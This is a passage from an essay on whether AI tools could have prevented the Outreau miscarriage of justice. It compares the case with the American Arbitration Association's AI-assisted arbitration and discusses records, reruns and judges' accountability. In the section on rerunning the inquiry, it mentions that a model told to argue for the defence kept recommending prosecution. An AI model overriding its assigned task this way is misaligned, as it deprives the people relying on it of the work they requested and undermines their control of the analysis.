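Burgaud chose the questions, ran the confrontations and dictated the minutes. In the arbitration service, the parties write the record and the AI only summarises it, so an arbitrator who distrusts a summary can open the original. An AI that interviewed witnesses would have Burgaud's role. It could at least keep every question word for word. A record like that at Outreau would have let a reviewer see whether anyone had suggested the Legrands' name to Badaoui. But if every court in a country used the same system, a bad way of questioning children would affect all their files, whereas Burgaud's habits affected only his own cases.

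The arbitration rules also limit the human reviewer to what the parties submitted. The AI works from the same material, so neither can look for a missing diary. A criminal court could give its reviewer more power. The law allowed the chamber at Douai to order new investigative steps, but it seldom did. An AI does not itself make a judge more willing to order a search, though a list of gaps in the file might make a refusal harder to explain.

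An AI could relieve the overload at Douai by finding the relevant pages in a 28-volume file. Whether judges then read more carefully depends on how the court uses the time saved. The American Arbitration Association expects its system to increase "the speed and volume of cases", and presents this as an opportunity for arbitrators. If the Douai chamber had used such a tool to hear 50 cases a sitting instead of 25, the judges would have had half as much time for each case.

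The arbitration service invites both sides to argue and to correct the AI's summaries, which gives them more say over the record than a suspect had over Burgaud's minutes. But the case goes ahead even if one side files nothing, and the parties cannot challenge the AI's reasoning because they don't see it before the award. An AI could write the missing side's argument, and the debate experiments suggest that hearing two sides helps. But that argument would still lack facts only the detainee knew, such as where he had been on Mother's Day.

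*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2023) provides some evidence about responsibility from real decisions. It compared Kentucky bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with similar cases in which they did not, and found that recommendations of leniency made judges more lenient. Albright attributes this to judges being partly protected from blame if they follow a recommendation and the defendant commits another crime. An AI that advised release might therefore have helped the Outreau detainees by making it safer for judges to free them. But if the AI had rated Badaoui's accusations as credible, it would have protected the judges from blame for keeping the defendants detained, which they did even without an AI.

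The arbitration service makes one named person responsible for the award, so responsibility is clearer than in a collective ruling by three judges. Its rules also protect that person and the association from liability. Arbitrators and judges commonly have such protection, and the French High Council of the Judiciary defended a similar rule for good reasons. But with this protection, an arbitrator who carelessly approves an award risks little beyond their reputation.

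A court that used AI to draft rulings could save each draft with the final ruling and count the changes. It could also plant errors in test files to see whether judges catch them. Neither measure would show whether a particular detainee was innocent.

### Running the inquiry again

Nobody could repeat Burgaud's investigation from the beginning, because by 2002 the children had given many interviews and the accusers had heard one another's answers. A new investigating judge such as Lacombe could only continue from the existing file.

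A reviewer can have an AI analyse the same written file afresh from different starting points. One run could leave out the group confrontations to test whether the case against Dausque still held. Others could begin with Badaoui's admission that she had made her sons invent an attacker, or with the assumption that Martel was innocent. If the conclusion changed with the starting point, the reviewer would know that the evidence had not settled the matter. The AI could also list every item that contradicted each accusation, such as Martel's golf competition.

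This advantage applies only to the analysis. If the AI had interviewed the children itself, a second run would be questioning witnesses whom the first had already influenced. Repeated runs of one model also tend to share its mistakes, so ten matching answers are not ten independent opinions. Relying on instructions alone is risky too, because the model that was asked to argue for the defence kept recommending prosecution. A different model, or a person who had not seen the first answer, would be a better test.

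Someone also has to ask for the second run. The American Arbitration Association lets its arbitrators "review or direct the AI as needed", so an arbitrator could request a draft in favour of the losing side. The rules do not require this or give the parties a right to demand it. A rerun would take far less work than the searches and confrontations that the judges refused at Outreau, so judges would have one less excuse to refuse it. A judge who was sure of the first answer could still call the request a delaying tactic, as Lacombe did with the request for old photographs.
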